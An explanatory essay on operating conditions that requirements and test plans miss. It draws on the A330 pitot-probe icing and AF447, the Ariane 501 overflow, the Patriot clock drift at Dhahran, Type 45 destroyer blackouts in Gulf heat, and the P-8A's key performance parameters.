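# Operating conditions left out of system requirements and test plans

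## What requirement and test documents say about operating conditions

Organisations that buy or certify complicated equipment rely on requirements documents and test plans. A requirements document states what a system must do, how well, and in which conditions. A test plan sets which conditions testers will try, how often, and how they will score the results. Operating conditions are everything outside the system that affects its performance, including weather, terrain, load, duration, users, adversaries, and other systems. A system's operating envelope is the full range of conditions in which it should work. No author can list every condition, so a system may satisfy both documents and still fail in a condition that neither mentions.

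The Airbus A330 works out its airspeed from the pressure of the air entering its pitot probes, which are heated, forward-facing tubes. If ice blocks a tube, the speed reading is wrong. European rules required the probes to withstand icing weather only up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. According to a 2009 interim report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, Airbus wrote a specification with 26 test points, ten for the weather in the rules and 16 beyond it. The Thales probe, fitted to most of the aircraft that later had trouble, met the whole specification and was certified in 1998. Airbus counted 32 events between November 2003 and June 2009 in which ice may have blocked at least two probes at once. All 13 cases of lost airspeed that the BEA studied closely happened between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, and in twelve of them the air was colder than −40 °C.

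On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. The blockage was not the only cause. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the autopilot disconnected, control inputs destabilised the flight path, and the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. In 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed readings, the aircraft had stayed within their flight envelopes. Australian investigators at the ATSB (2011) found that the probes met the relevant design specifications, but that those specifications were not sufficient for some conditions the aircraft could encounter.

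The rules stopped at −40 °C because colder cloud is commonly thought to hold no supercooled liquid water, which is what freezes onto a wing. Ice crystals can still fill a forward-facing tube below that temperature. Airbus included crystals in its extra tests, with an assumed diameter of 1 mm, at a time when scientists knew little about the make-up of clouds above 30,000 feet. It also had the testers reduce the heating power, multiply the amount of water specified in the rules by up to two to allow for the probe's position on the aircraft, and then double it again as a margin. These changes added margin against too much water but provided no evidence about higher, colder cloud.

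### From a stated need to use in service

Information about an operating condition passes through many people between those who want a system and those who use it. This chain is unusually explicit in US defence procurement. *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), a US Department of Defense manual for people who plan tests, lists the documents involved.

The requirements process begins with a statement of need or a concept of operations, for which the military service that wants the system is responsible. A joint body used to validate the services' requirement documents, but in August 2025 the Department of Defense memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* directed it to stop as far as the law allows. The statement of need or concept of operations describes conditions only in broad terms, covering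 what forces cannot do now and how they would operate the new system in its intended environment.

The requirements document sets numerical requirements for the system. Those the buyer considers essential are called key performance parameters, and the minimum acceptable value for each is its threshold. A companion document, the mission profile, forecasts how often users will operate the system in each of its modes. An operating condition can therefore appear in the mission profile but be missing from the key performance parameters.

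Some parameters include no operating conditions. Barker and Sando (2020), in *Army test experts identify five missteps in requirements development*, collected real examples from recent US Army documents, many of which the Army revised before approval. One example, for a sensor, requires a "99.9 percent probability of detection." They object that the figure is too ambitious, since a soldier's error or bad weather could cause the sensor to fail the test. They don't discuss the requirement's failure to specify what must be detected, at what distance, in what weather, and by whom. A contractor could meet the requirement as worded by testing the sensor on a clear afternoon with an expert operator.

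People leave such lines vague partly because specific requirements take so many trials to test. The Army's usual standard is 80 percent statistical confidence. To show 99.9 percent detection at that level, a sensor needs 1,609 detections in a row, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,609 times falls just below 0.2. That number covers only one set of conditions, so testing day and night separately doubles it.

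The article treats weather and user error as having little to do with a sensor's core capability, although anyone who uses the sensor in the field will meet both. Yet elsewhere it warns against limiting a requirement to specific domains, and calls such limits "an attempt to exclude potential system failures that exist in reality". It also criticises a parameter requiring an artillery round to be effective against moving targets, because crews rarely fire at moving targets and the testing would be long and expensive. It suggests asking whether the Army would still want the system if it failed the requirement, which is a sensible way to decide what to call essential. But a condition dropped from the key parameters because it is rare may then be dropped from the test plan too, and that is a separate decision that needs its own justification.

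The next document is the contract specification, in which engineers break the top-level requirements into requirements for each subsystem that suppliers work to. General requirements tend to narrow at this stage to what can be measured. The European rules required equipment to function in all foreseeable operational conditions and probe heating to prevent any malfunction due to icing. They also contained an appendix with altitudes, temperatures and water concentrations. A supplier can test against the values in that appendix, but not against "all foreseeable conditions".

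The manual makes the programme manager and a working group of testers responsible for the overall test strategy, and each service's operational test agency writes the plans for its own test events. The writers must describe the intended operating environment, the conditions and number of runs in each event, and any limitations of the testing, with a remedy for each, which gives them a place to record what the tests will leave out. A companion policy, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), calls for "operationally relevant extreme conditions". However, its glossary defines "operationally relevant" by what a unit can expect to encounter, so a plan can omit a condition that nobody expects without breaking a rule.

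Test facilities also limit the conditions a plan can include. According to the BEA, no wind tunnel can reproduce all the conditions a crew may meet. If a test calls for air at 190 metres per second and the tunnel reaches only 161, the testers add water until the probe receives as much as it would at 190, and the certification authorities accept the substitute.

An official then decides whether to accept the system, usually based on a summary. For the probes, the file included a declaration that the equipment met the regulations and the manufacturer's specification. The authority could rely on the manufacturer's internal checks without examining the whole file. In US defence, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the Pentagon's independent weapons tester, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has reported.

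The deciding official may also see a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed although the system has not met a requirement or a test criterion. For example, one rule requires testers to fire real weapons at a complete, combat-loaded system. To waive it, the programme manager has to estimate the cost and explain why the test is impractical, DOT&E has to certify an alternative, and the Secretary of Defense has to inform Congress. This process is slow and leaves a signed record, but a programme needs no waiver for a condition that nobody wrote down.

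The last stage is use, when reports of problems should go back to manufacturers and regulators. In late 2008 Airbus presented European regulators with 17 cases of temporarily blocked pitot probes, nine of them from that year. It had also correctly told Air France that its probes met much stricter criteria than the regulations required, but this did not address the airline's concern about ice crystals at cruising altitude. In March 2009 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that the situation did not justify making airlines change their probes. After the accident, EASA updated its technical standards for pitot tubes and began work on new certification rules for icing.

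### Checking against the specification and checking against the purpose

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does the job people want it for. *Test and Evaluation* (2024), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, matches these to the two main kinds of military test. In a developmental test, which is verification, testers compare the system or its parts with the technical specification. An operational test is validation, and US law defines it as a field test under realistic operational conditions to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

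Barker and Sando explain the difference between verification and validation with a man called Russell, who wants a truck to pull his family camper into the mountains. If he wrote requirements only for top speed and fuel efficiency, a truck could meet both and he still wouldn't know whether it could tow the camper safely. That depends on things like towing capacity, braking and a tow hitch. The truck would pass verification because it met the written requirements, but to validate it, Russell would have to hitch up the camper and drive to the mountains.

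An operational test is therefore more likely to catch a condition that the requirements missed, but it can miss one too. Under the Department of Defense policy, testers derive their scenarios from the concept of operations and similar documents, so a condition missing from those documents can also be missing from the test. The Defense Science Board also points out that a programme sets its requirements early, from what it knows and projects about adversaries, while the final operational assessment may come years later. By then the operating environment has often changed, and a system that meets every requirement may no longer meet the need.

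Much of the validation of the A330 probes ended up happening in airline service. In April 2009 Airbus proposed that Air France test a newer Thales probe on its aircraft in real conditions. Air France decided to fit it across its long-range Airbus fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the accident, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old model.

### Specified, tested and encountered conditions

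Specified conditions are those named in the requirements, tested conditions are those included in the tests, and encountered conditions are those that occur when the system is used. For example, suppose Russell's written order for his truck covers towing on level roads and driving in desert heat, and the dealer tests the truck without a trailer.

| Condition | Specified | Tested | Encountered |
|---|---|---|---|
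| Motorway, no trailer | yes | yes | yes |
| Desert heat, no trailer | yes | yes | no |
| Level road, towing the camper | yes | no | yes |
| Mountain descent, towing, brakes hot | no | no | yes |

The desert test cost money and gave Russell no information he will use. Nobody tested the promised towing on a level road, but anyone can find that gap by comparing the order with the test record. The mountain descent is harder to find because it is missing from both documents, so someone has to look at the mountains themselves.

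Testers can also go beyond the specification, as Airbus went beyond the regulations with its 16 extra points. Even then, a condition marked "tested" may not have been tested as it occurs in service. Airbus had tested "ice crystals" at a size it had assumed, which may not have matched the crystals that aircraft fly through. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA found the official criteria "not representative of the conditions that are really encountered at high altitude".

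A condition counts as "harder" when engineers expect performance to fall in it or do not know what performance will be. The mountain descent is hard because any driver can predict that brakes will work less well on it. High cloud was hard because engineers did not know how the probes would perform in it. Harshness in the everyday sense is a poor guide to which conditions are harder, since the probes failed in air below −40 °C, which by the accepted physics carried less risk of ice on the wings.

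### A declared limit and an omission

Requirements can legitimately exclude a hard condition if somebody declares the limit to users and somebody or something enforces it in use. For example, a manufacturer may build a truck that cannot tow, provided that it tells buyers so and fits no hitch. Developers of automated vehicles declare their limits as an operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which they designed the system. When requirements simply omit a condition, nobody tells users about the limit, and nothing stops them from using the system in that condition.

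Some cases fall in between, and the probes were one. The appendix gave 30,000 feet as the upper limit of its icing conditions. But it was a standard for certifying equipment, and it did not keep airliners out of cloud above that height, where they routinely cruise. For pilots, the limit had the same effect as an omission. The BEA's analysis of flight 447 noted that the crew talked several times about the storm belt ahead and its turbulence. They never mentioned the risk of losing their airspeed readings in ice crystals. Pilots had received some information about earlier incidents, but not enough for them to treat blocked probes as a threat to manage in cruise.

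## How an unstated assumption lets a system pass: Ariane 5 and Patriot

The 30,000-foot limit behind the A330's probes was published in the icing rules. Engineers also rely on facts that they never write into a requirement, often because those facts have always held. Such assumptions led to two failures in the 1990s, one of the European Ariane 5 rocket and one of an American Patriot air defence battery.

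### The logic of a requirement

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it a compact formula in a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, treats it as the field's default view:

K, S ⊢ R

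R is the requirement, a condition in the world that the customer wants the system to bring about. S is the specification, which states what the machine must do, using only things it can sense or control. K is domain knowledge, the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that R can be deduced from K and S. So if K is true and the machine meets S, the customer gets R.

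Jackson (1997) uses a lift as an example in *The meaning of requirements*. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor (R). The controller can't observe the car directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Both facts belong to K. They allow a very simple S, which is to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on and then switch it off. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

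Now suppose the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches. The controller still switches the motor off at the right moment, so it satisfies S and would pass any test of the controller alone. But the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor. K is now false, and R fails although S is met. A false K doesn't always cause a failure, but engineers then have no grounds for ruling one out.

Verification checks the machine against S but does not check K. Zave and Jackson listed five conditions for completing requirements work, which Jureta quotes in full. One is a proof that R follows from K and S, and another is a proof that K and S are consistent. For K itself, they require only that people have "checked informally" that each statement is true of the environment. A stricter requirement would hardly be possible because, as Jackson points out, any general statement about the physical world may have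 an unlimited number of exceptions. K also has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, so part of it is a forecast.

Jackson's ⊢ sign means that R must follow from K and S "with no further knowledge of the environment", so K has to contain every fact that the argument uses. In practice, engineers leave some out, and the argument still looks complete because readers supply the missing facts without noticing. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to machine learning, where the assumptions are harder to list because a system's behaviour depends implicitly on its training data.

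### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board to find out why. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to one number that was too big for the space reserved for it in the software.

On Ariane 5, an inertial reference unit used gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The main computer used the result to swivel the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

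Part of that software aligned the unit before launch by finding the direction of gravity and of north while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds. A normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, so leaving the function running let them restart the countdown and still use a short launch window. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The function therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results had no use.

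One of those results was the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. That type of integer can't hold anything above 32,767, so converting a larger value causes an error.

Engineers had checked every operation that could cause such an error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because extra checks take processor time, and the target for the unit's computer was a maximum workload of 80 percent. The project partners reasoned that these three variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, because that rocket's early trajectory kept the value well below the limit. On Ariane 5's trajectory, horizontal speed builds up five times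 as fast.

The end came quickly. These times run from the command to ignite the main engine, about seven seconds before lift-off:

1. At 36.7 seconds, the horizontal bias in the standby unit went over the limit. The unit reported an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.
2. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit did the same, because it was running the same software and sensing the same motion.
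3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.
4. At 39 seconds, with the rocket more than 20 degrees off the direction of the airflow, aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart and it destroyed itself.

The shutdown rule depended on a second assumption. The Ariane programme usually planned only for random hardware faults, which normally affect one unit at a time. When a unit has a random fault, it makes sense to switch it off and rely on the other. But a design error is present in both copies, so here the rule switched off two units with working hardware. The board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's attitude.

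In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) was for the main computer to receive correct attitude data throughout the flight. The specification (S) included the conversion to 16 bits and the instruction to shut down after any error. The domain knowledge (K) had to include two claims, that the horizontal bias would stay within the 16-bit range and that errors would come from random hardware faults. Both inertial reference units met the specification, but neither claim was true on 4 June.

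### From the specification to the tests

The project already had the information that would have disproved the first claim, but the partners "jointly agreed not to include the Ariane 5 trajectory data" in the inertial unit's requirements and specification. The board gives no reason for that agreement and found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

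Testers put the unit through environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but they never tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. The board's main explanation is that the specification didn't include the trajectory. Testers couldn't have reproduced a launch's accelerations on a bench, but they could have fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable rotated it. The board had no doubt that this test would have exposed the problem.

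There was a second chance at a facility where engineers simulated whole flights, with many real pieces of equipment connected in a closed loop. In such a loop, the equipment's outputs steer the simulated rocket and its motion feeds back to the equipment. The original plan was to include the real inertial units and feed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 the project changed its mind and replaced them with software models, for four reasons:

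- The units should count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The electronics producing the artificial signals weren't precise enough for checking navigation accuracy.
- Engineers could simulate failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

The board accepted all four as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. It would have preferred to test the real equipment as part of the whole system, even with some loss of accuracy.

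The first reason deserves the most attention, because it depended on the earlier omission. The test programme's logic was that each level should check what the level before could not. Under that logic, engineers may replace a unit with a model if earlier tests have covered everything the unit has to do. The inertial unit's tests had not, but someone comparing them with its specification would have found nothing missing. As a result, no ground test combined the real unit with the real trajectory:

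| Test | Real inertial unit | Ariane 5 trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification of the unit | yes | no |
| Electrical integration checks | yes | no |
| Closed-loop simulation, as first planned | yes | yes |
| Closed-loop simulation, as carried out | no | yes |
| Flight 501 | yes | yes |

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory recorded from the flight, and the software failed in the same way. Outside experts and all the major partners had taken part in the reviews before launch, but they missed both the software's limits and the gap in the tests. The board wanted to make declaring such limits mandatory for every mission-critical device.

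Ariane was not the only program to skip the whole-system test. *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists inaccurate models and missing system-level integration tests among the flaws in the Pentagon's testing of weapons software.

### Was it a software error?

The board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software". Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, disagreed within months. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he accepts the board's account of events but argues that no mistake by the software engineers caused the failure. He blames faults in capturing the requirements and the assumptions about the environment, and in designing and sizing the on-board computing system.

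Le Lann argues that the horizontal bias depends on a physical quantity, the rocket's horizontal velocity, so someone other than the programmer had to supply its range. Programmers can choose the range only of variables that are purely internal to a program. To show that the failure did not depend on the conversion being done in software, he imagines the same conversion built into a chip with the same 16 bits of space. The flight would have failed in the same way, and the board would presumably have called it a hardware error. He adds that Flight 501 would still have failed if engineers had proved every module correct against its specification.

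That last argument applies K, S ⊢ R to a real rocket, and it is hard to fault, because a proof that a module meets S doesn't show that K is true. The argument about blame is weaker. Engineers identified the horizontal bias as a risk and chose to leave it unprotected, so somebody misjudged the physics. But partners at several contractual levels made that decision together, which supports Le Lann's view that the error wasn't simply a programming slip.

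The board's view is also closer to Le Lann's than he suggests. The board itself blamed the missing test on the missing trajectory data. It recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives from equipment.

Le Lann would require engineers to prove a design correct before anyone builds it, using a kind of method his own group had developed. They would have to list every variable the system shares with its environment, and the customer would have to give a range for each. For Ariane 5, someone would have had to ask a flight engineer how fast the rocket would move sideways, and asking might have been enough to save it. The proof would still depend on a correct answer. Le Lann describes the flight as in effect a costly "continuation of an incomplete testing procedure" and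 puts the loss at about 1.9 billion francs, or $370 million, plus a year's delay.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

Ariane's engineers could have looked up the new operating conditions before the launch. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, was already in service when its operating conditions changed.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) says the Patriot was designed to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A battery was expected to move around to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours at one location. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead placed Patriots in mostly permanent positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel to defend against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about Mach 5. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the air base there had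 been running continuously for over 100 hours and did not engage the Scud.

When a Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. It then processes only what the radar finds in that area, called the range gate. The prediction uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time shifts the gate away from the object.

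The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer had to multiply the count by 1/10. In binary, 1/10 goes on for ever (0.000110011001100...), just as 1/3 does in decimal, and the Patriot's registers had room for only 24 bits. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, cutting off the rest made each tick wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, that adds up:

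- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

With more decimal places, the total is 0.3433 seconds, which is GAO's figure. At GAO's stated speed of 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second), a Scud would travel about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table lists 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, and GAO doesn't explain the difference. The battery would have looked in the wrong place with either figure.

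| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres, GAO's figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's report leaves out the fact that the timing error could have mostly cancelled. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times contain nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of it. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains why this didn't happen. The program contained a subroutine for converting time more accurately, but programmers hadn't inserted it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. Because of this partial improvement, the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled and the length of the run affected tracking.

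On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. Officials there said the system can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, a battery would reach that point after about 20 hours (8 × 50/20). But Army officials didn't use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

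Army officials released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify a duration. According to GAO, they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

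So the Army kept assuming that runs were short despite direct evidence to the contrary, perhaps partly because it had little evidence of its own. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided not to attach external ones because they feared causing a shutdown. The Israelis did use recorders and discovered the drift that way.

An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. GAO established only why the battery failed to track the Scud that hit it.

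### Why reuse hides conditions

Each system relied on an assumption that had been true of its earlier use. The horizontal bias stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, and a Patriot battery that moved every few hours would presumably have been shut down and restarted often enough to keep its clock error small. Engineers then put the Ariane 4 software into a new rocket. The Patriot remained in Army air defence units, as designed, but it faced a different enemy and was operated differently.

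A system's good record is weak evidence that it will work under new conditions. Each successful Ariane 4 flight showed that the alignment software worked when the horizontal bias was small. No number of these flights could show what happened above 32,767, because the value never got that high. Yet people tend to credit such a record to the equipment alone and overlook the conditions. The board warned against assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the inertial units for Ariane 5.

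Reuse also removes an occasion to ask about operating conditions. Engineers who design a part from scratch have to choose a range for each input, and somebody may ask where the numbers come from. With a reused part, those choices have already been made. The reasons for leaving three variables unprotected on Ariane were hard to recover, since the board found no direct justification in the source code. The partners had agreed on the decision, but the volume of documents obscured it from outside reviewers.

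Changing working software is risky, as the half-finished improvement to the Patriot's timekeeping shows. The board presumed that similar caution was why Ariane 5 kept the alignment function. Le Lann replies that bug-free software is of little use if it "does not implement what is needed". Engineers can check an old assumption without changing the code. On Ariane, they could have run the existing software against the new trajectory, as investigators did after the accident.

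The formula K, S ⊢ R doesn't help with this by itself, because it doesn't record when the domain knowledge K was valid. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), a paper on engineering AI agents, points out that the classical argument treats domain knowledge as invariant. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software written by such agents, recommends making important assumptions about things like workload, timing and platform "explicit, monitored, and versioned". On Ariane 5, versioning could have meant a note that the limit on horizontal bias had been justified only for Ariane 4's trajectory. For the Patriot, monitoring could have been as simple as a display of the hours since the last restart, with an instruction to restart well before 20 hours.

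## How requirements come to describe easier use than the system will see

The Patriot's requirements suited the job its designers had in mind, and problems arose when that job changed. Other requirements are too easy from the start because they describe easier use than the system will see.

In 2013 Michael Gilmore, then head of DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found several cases where an adequate test had to go beyond the requirements documents. He gave two reasons in DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report*. Some requirements set technical parameters that have little to do with the mission. Others cover only specific conditions, although the armed services "will certainly employ the system in other conditions".

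A requirement can cover a full range of operating conditions and still not address the mission. For example, a patrol aircraft's radio may have to work in every climate on earth, but meeting that requirement doesn't show whether the crew can find a submarine. A requirement can also address the mission but set conditions that are too easy. If a truck has to protect its crew from a bomb, passing the test means little when the test bomb is smaller than the enemy's.

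Requirements can describe easier use than the system will see because, according to Gilmore, authors commonly worry that a test will become unwieldy or excessive unless they limit the conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, because some authors forecast the system's use wrongly or pick whatever is easiest to measure.

### A wrong forecast: the Type 45 destroyers

The Royal Navy's six Type 45 air defence destroyers began entering service around 2010. Their gas turbines drive generators, which power both the propulsion motors and everything else on board, whereas gas turbines on earlier British warships drove the propellers through a gearbox. The main generators use the WR-21, a Rolls-Royce gas turbine rated at 21 megawatts, and are supplemented by two diesel generators of only 2 megawatts each.

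HMS Daring, the first Type 45 destroyer, lost all power early in its commissioning, and others in the class had blackouts too. Heat was one of the causes. Tomas Leahy of Rolls-Royce explained the mechanism to the House of Commons Defence Committee in June 2016. A gas turbine needs a large mass of air flowing through it, and hot air is less dense, so any gas turbine produces less power in hot weather. On an older destroyer, the crew would notice only a slightly lower top speed. On the Type 45, the electrical load stayed at 21 megawatts, which was more than the turbine could now supply. The overloaded generator slowed down, and the frequency of its current fell. A circuit breaker that protected the system from low frequency then disconnected the generator. The diesels were far too small to take over, so the ship lost power.

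John Hudson, who ran BAE Systems' UK maritime businesses, said that in the Gulf the cooling system caused condensation inside the motors' drive units, which also led to electrical failures. He said the diesels were so small because the Ministry of Defence wanted to run the WR-21 as much as possible, since it is unusually economical at low power, and because the designers assumed it would be very reliable.

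Leahy told the committee that the engine and the wider system met the ministry's specification, but that ships in the Gulf were operating in "far more arduous conditions". John Spellar, one of the MPs, objected that the loss of power in hot air was basic physics and that the specification should have allowed for it. The chair then asked why the heat had surprised a navy with such a long history in the region. Hudson said the Navy knew the Gulf well, but that the ship's operating profile assumed "there would not be repeated and continuous operations in the Gulf". The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Restoring the Fleet* (2016) called the lack of a requirement for sustained operation in such heat "an inexcusable failing".

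The Ministry of Defence denied that the Type 45's requirements left out hot climates. *Type 45 Destroyers* (Dunne, 2016), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that the ships were designed for everything "from sub-Arctic to extreme tropical environments". The government repeated this in its formal reply, published in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Restoring the Fleet* (2017). When it bought the WR-21 turbine, the government knew that the engine would lose power in hot air and accepted this. It expected the propulsion control system to reduce the load gradually, but the system did not.

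The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Naval Procurement* (2016) records a third version, given at a hearing in July 2016 by Admiral Sir Philip Jones, then head of the Royal Navy. He said the ships could operate almost up to their design temperatures, but that high summer in the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf was occasionally hotter than that. He said the power system was "degrading catastrophically" instead of gracefully.

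These accounts conflict on whether Gulf temperatures fell within the specification, and no witness gave the committee the figure that would settle it. Jones's version is hard to reconcile with a design for extreme tropical conditions year-round. But the ministry and BAE may both be partly right, since the ministry was describing a range of climates and Hudson was describing how often and how long ships would stay in one of them. A design standard can include very hot air while the operating profile assumes that ships will rarely encounter it, and engineers who believe the profile will worry less about what happens in that heat.

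All sides agreed that the engineers knew the turbine would lose power in the heat, and that whatever was meant to handle this failed. The Navy could have accepted a ship that lost some speed in the hottest months but kept its radar on. The essential requirement was therefore predictable behaviour when the turbine could not deliver its rated power, with a test to show it. The committee's criticism was slightly misdirected because it called for the ships to operate "at full capacity" in hot regions, which would probably have meant buying larger turbines.

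Heat doesn't explain all the failures, either. The WR-21 had over 8,000 hours of testing, but after about 5,000 of them its developers changed the recuperator, a heat exchanger that saves fuel by reusing exhaust heat. The new design was therefore tested for only about 3,000 hours, and the problems in service appeared after 4,000 to 5,000. Hudson conceded that the test facilities had not exactly matched the ship. The ministry rightly rejected the committee's word "truncated", since the testers had completed the programme as planned, but the planned programme could still have been too short.

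### Repairing the Type 45

The first repairs changed how the system handled a weakened turbine. Shephard Media's *Gulf temperatures reduce WR-21 output* describes one as effectively a limiter in the engine management that lets the crew allow for the climate. According to the government's 2017 reply, HMS Defender then spent nine months deployed to the Gulf without losing an operational day to power and propulsion failures. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one deployment by one ship.

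The larger repair, the Power Improvement Project, addresses the weak backup. Jones told the House of Commons Defence Committee that bigger diesel generators would carry more of the load and could also propel the ship, so crews would need to run the WR-21 less often. The ministry set aside £280 million in 2015 and pays the full cost, because the contractors' liabilities under the original contract don't cover the modifications.

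Pollard (2025), in *Warships*, a minister's answer from December 2025, listed three ships as upgraded (Dauntless, Daring and Dragon), two as in the yards (Defender and Diamond) and one as still waiting (Duncan). The Ministry of Defence expected to finish all six by 2028, and Coaker (2026), in *Type 45 Destroyers*, described the upgrades as "on target" in January 2026. Ministers have given little detail on results. Pollard (2025), in *HMS Dauntless*, reported "increased resilience and confidence" in the first upgraded ship's power system but gave no failure rates.

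A ship can remain in port after its upgrade is complete. *Advanced British warship nears return to fleet* (Allison, 2026) reports that HMS Daring took on fuel in September 2026 for the first time in years. It had been out of service since April 2017. The upgrade accounts for only part of that time, since Daring returned to Portsmouth in early 2023 and then stayed moored there.

### Measuring the aircraft instead of the hunt: the P-8A

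The P-8A Poseidon is a US Navy patrol aircraft, based on the Boeing 737 and used mainly to find and sink submarines. Its crew drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for a submarine or detect echoes from it, and attacks with torpedoes. Gilmore used the P-8A as his example of requirements unrelated to the mission.

The aircraft's key performance parameters covered reliability, self-protection equipment, radios, and the ability to carry a specified load of sonobuoys and weapons a specified distance. None of them required it to find a submarine. Gilmore wrote that, in an extreme case, the contractor could satisfy all of them with an aircraft that had "no mission capability whatsoever".

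He didn't explain why the Navy chose these parameters, but they are clearly easier to test than how well the aircraft hunts submarines. An engineer can check a payload on the ground, and a test crew can measure range in a few flights. Testing the hunt requires a submarine whose captain is trying to hide, a trained aircrew and enough repetitions to separate skill from luck. The results will also vary with the depth of the water, the noise in it and the type of submarine. So the first fault can lead to the second, because nobody has to ask which conditions make a task hard if the requirements don't specify the task.

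Gilmore's extreme case is a logical point, and nobody planned to build an otherwise empty airliner full of sonobuoys. The Navy also had submarine-hunting requirements below the level of the key parameters, including one for searching wide areas of ocean by sound. The level still matters because programme reviews typically focus on compliance with the key parameters and a second tier of "key system attributes". A programme can therefore do well at each review while nobody knows how well the crew can find submarines.

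Lower-ranking requirements are also easier to set aside. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* records that the Navy waived the wide-area search requirement for the first full operational test, which began in September 2012, and postponed the sonar system the aircraft needed for such searches. Earlier developmental tests had included few searches for realistic submarine targets. To make up for the gap in the key parameters, the operational testers measured how well crews performed the mission. According to Magnuson's *Kendall Pushes Back on Criticism of Navy's P-8A Poseidon*, they concluded that the aircraft was not effective for wide-area submarine search.

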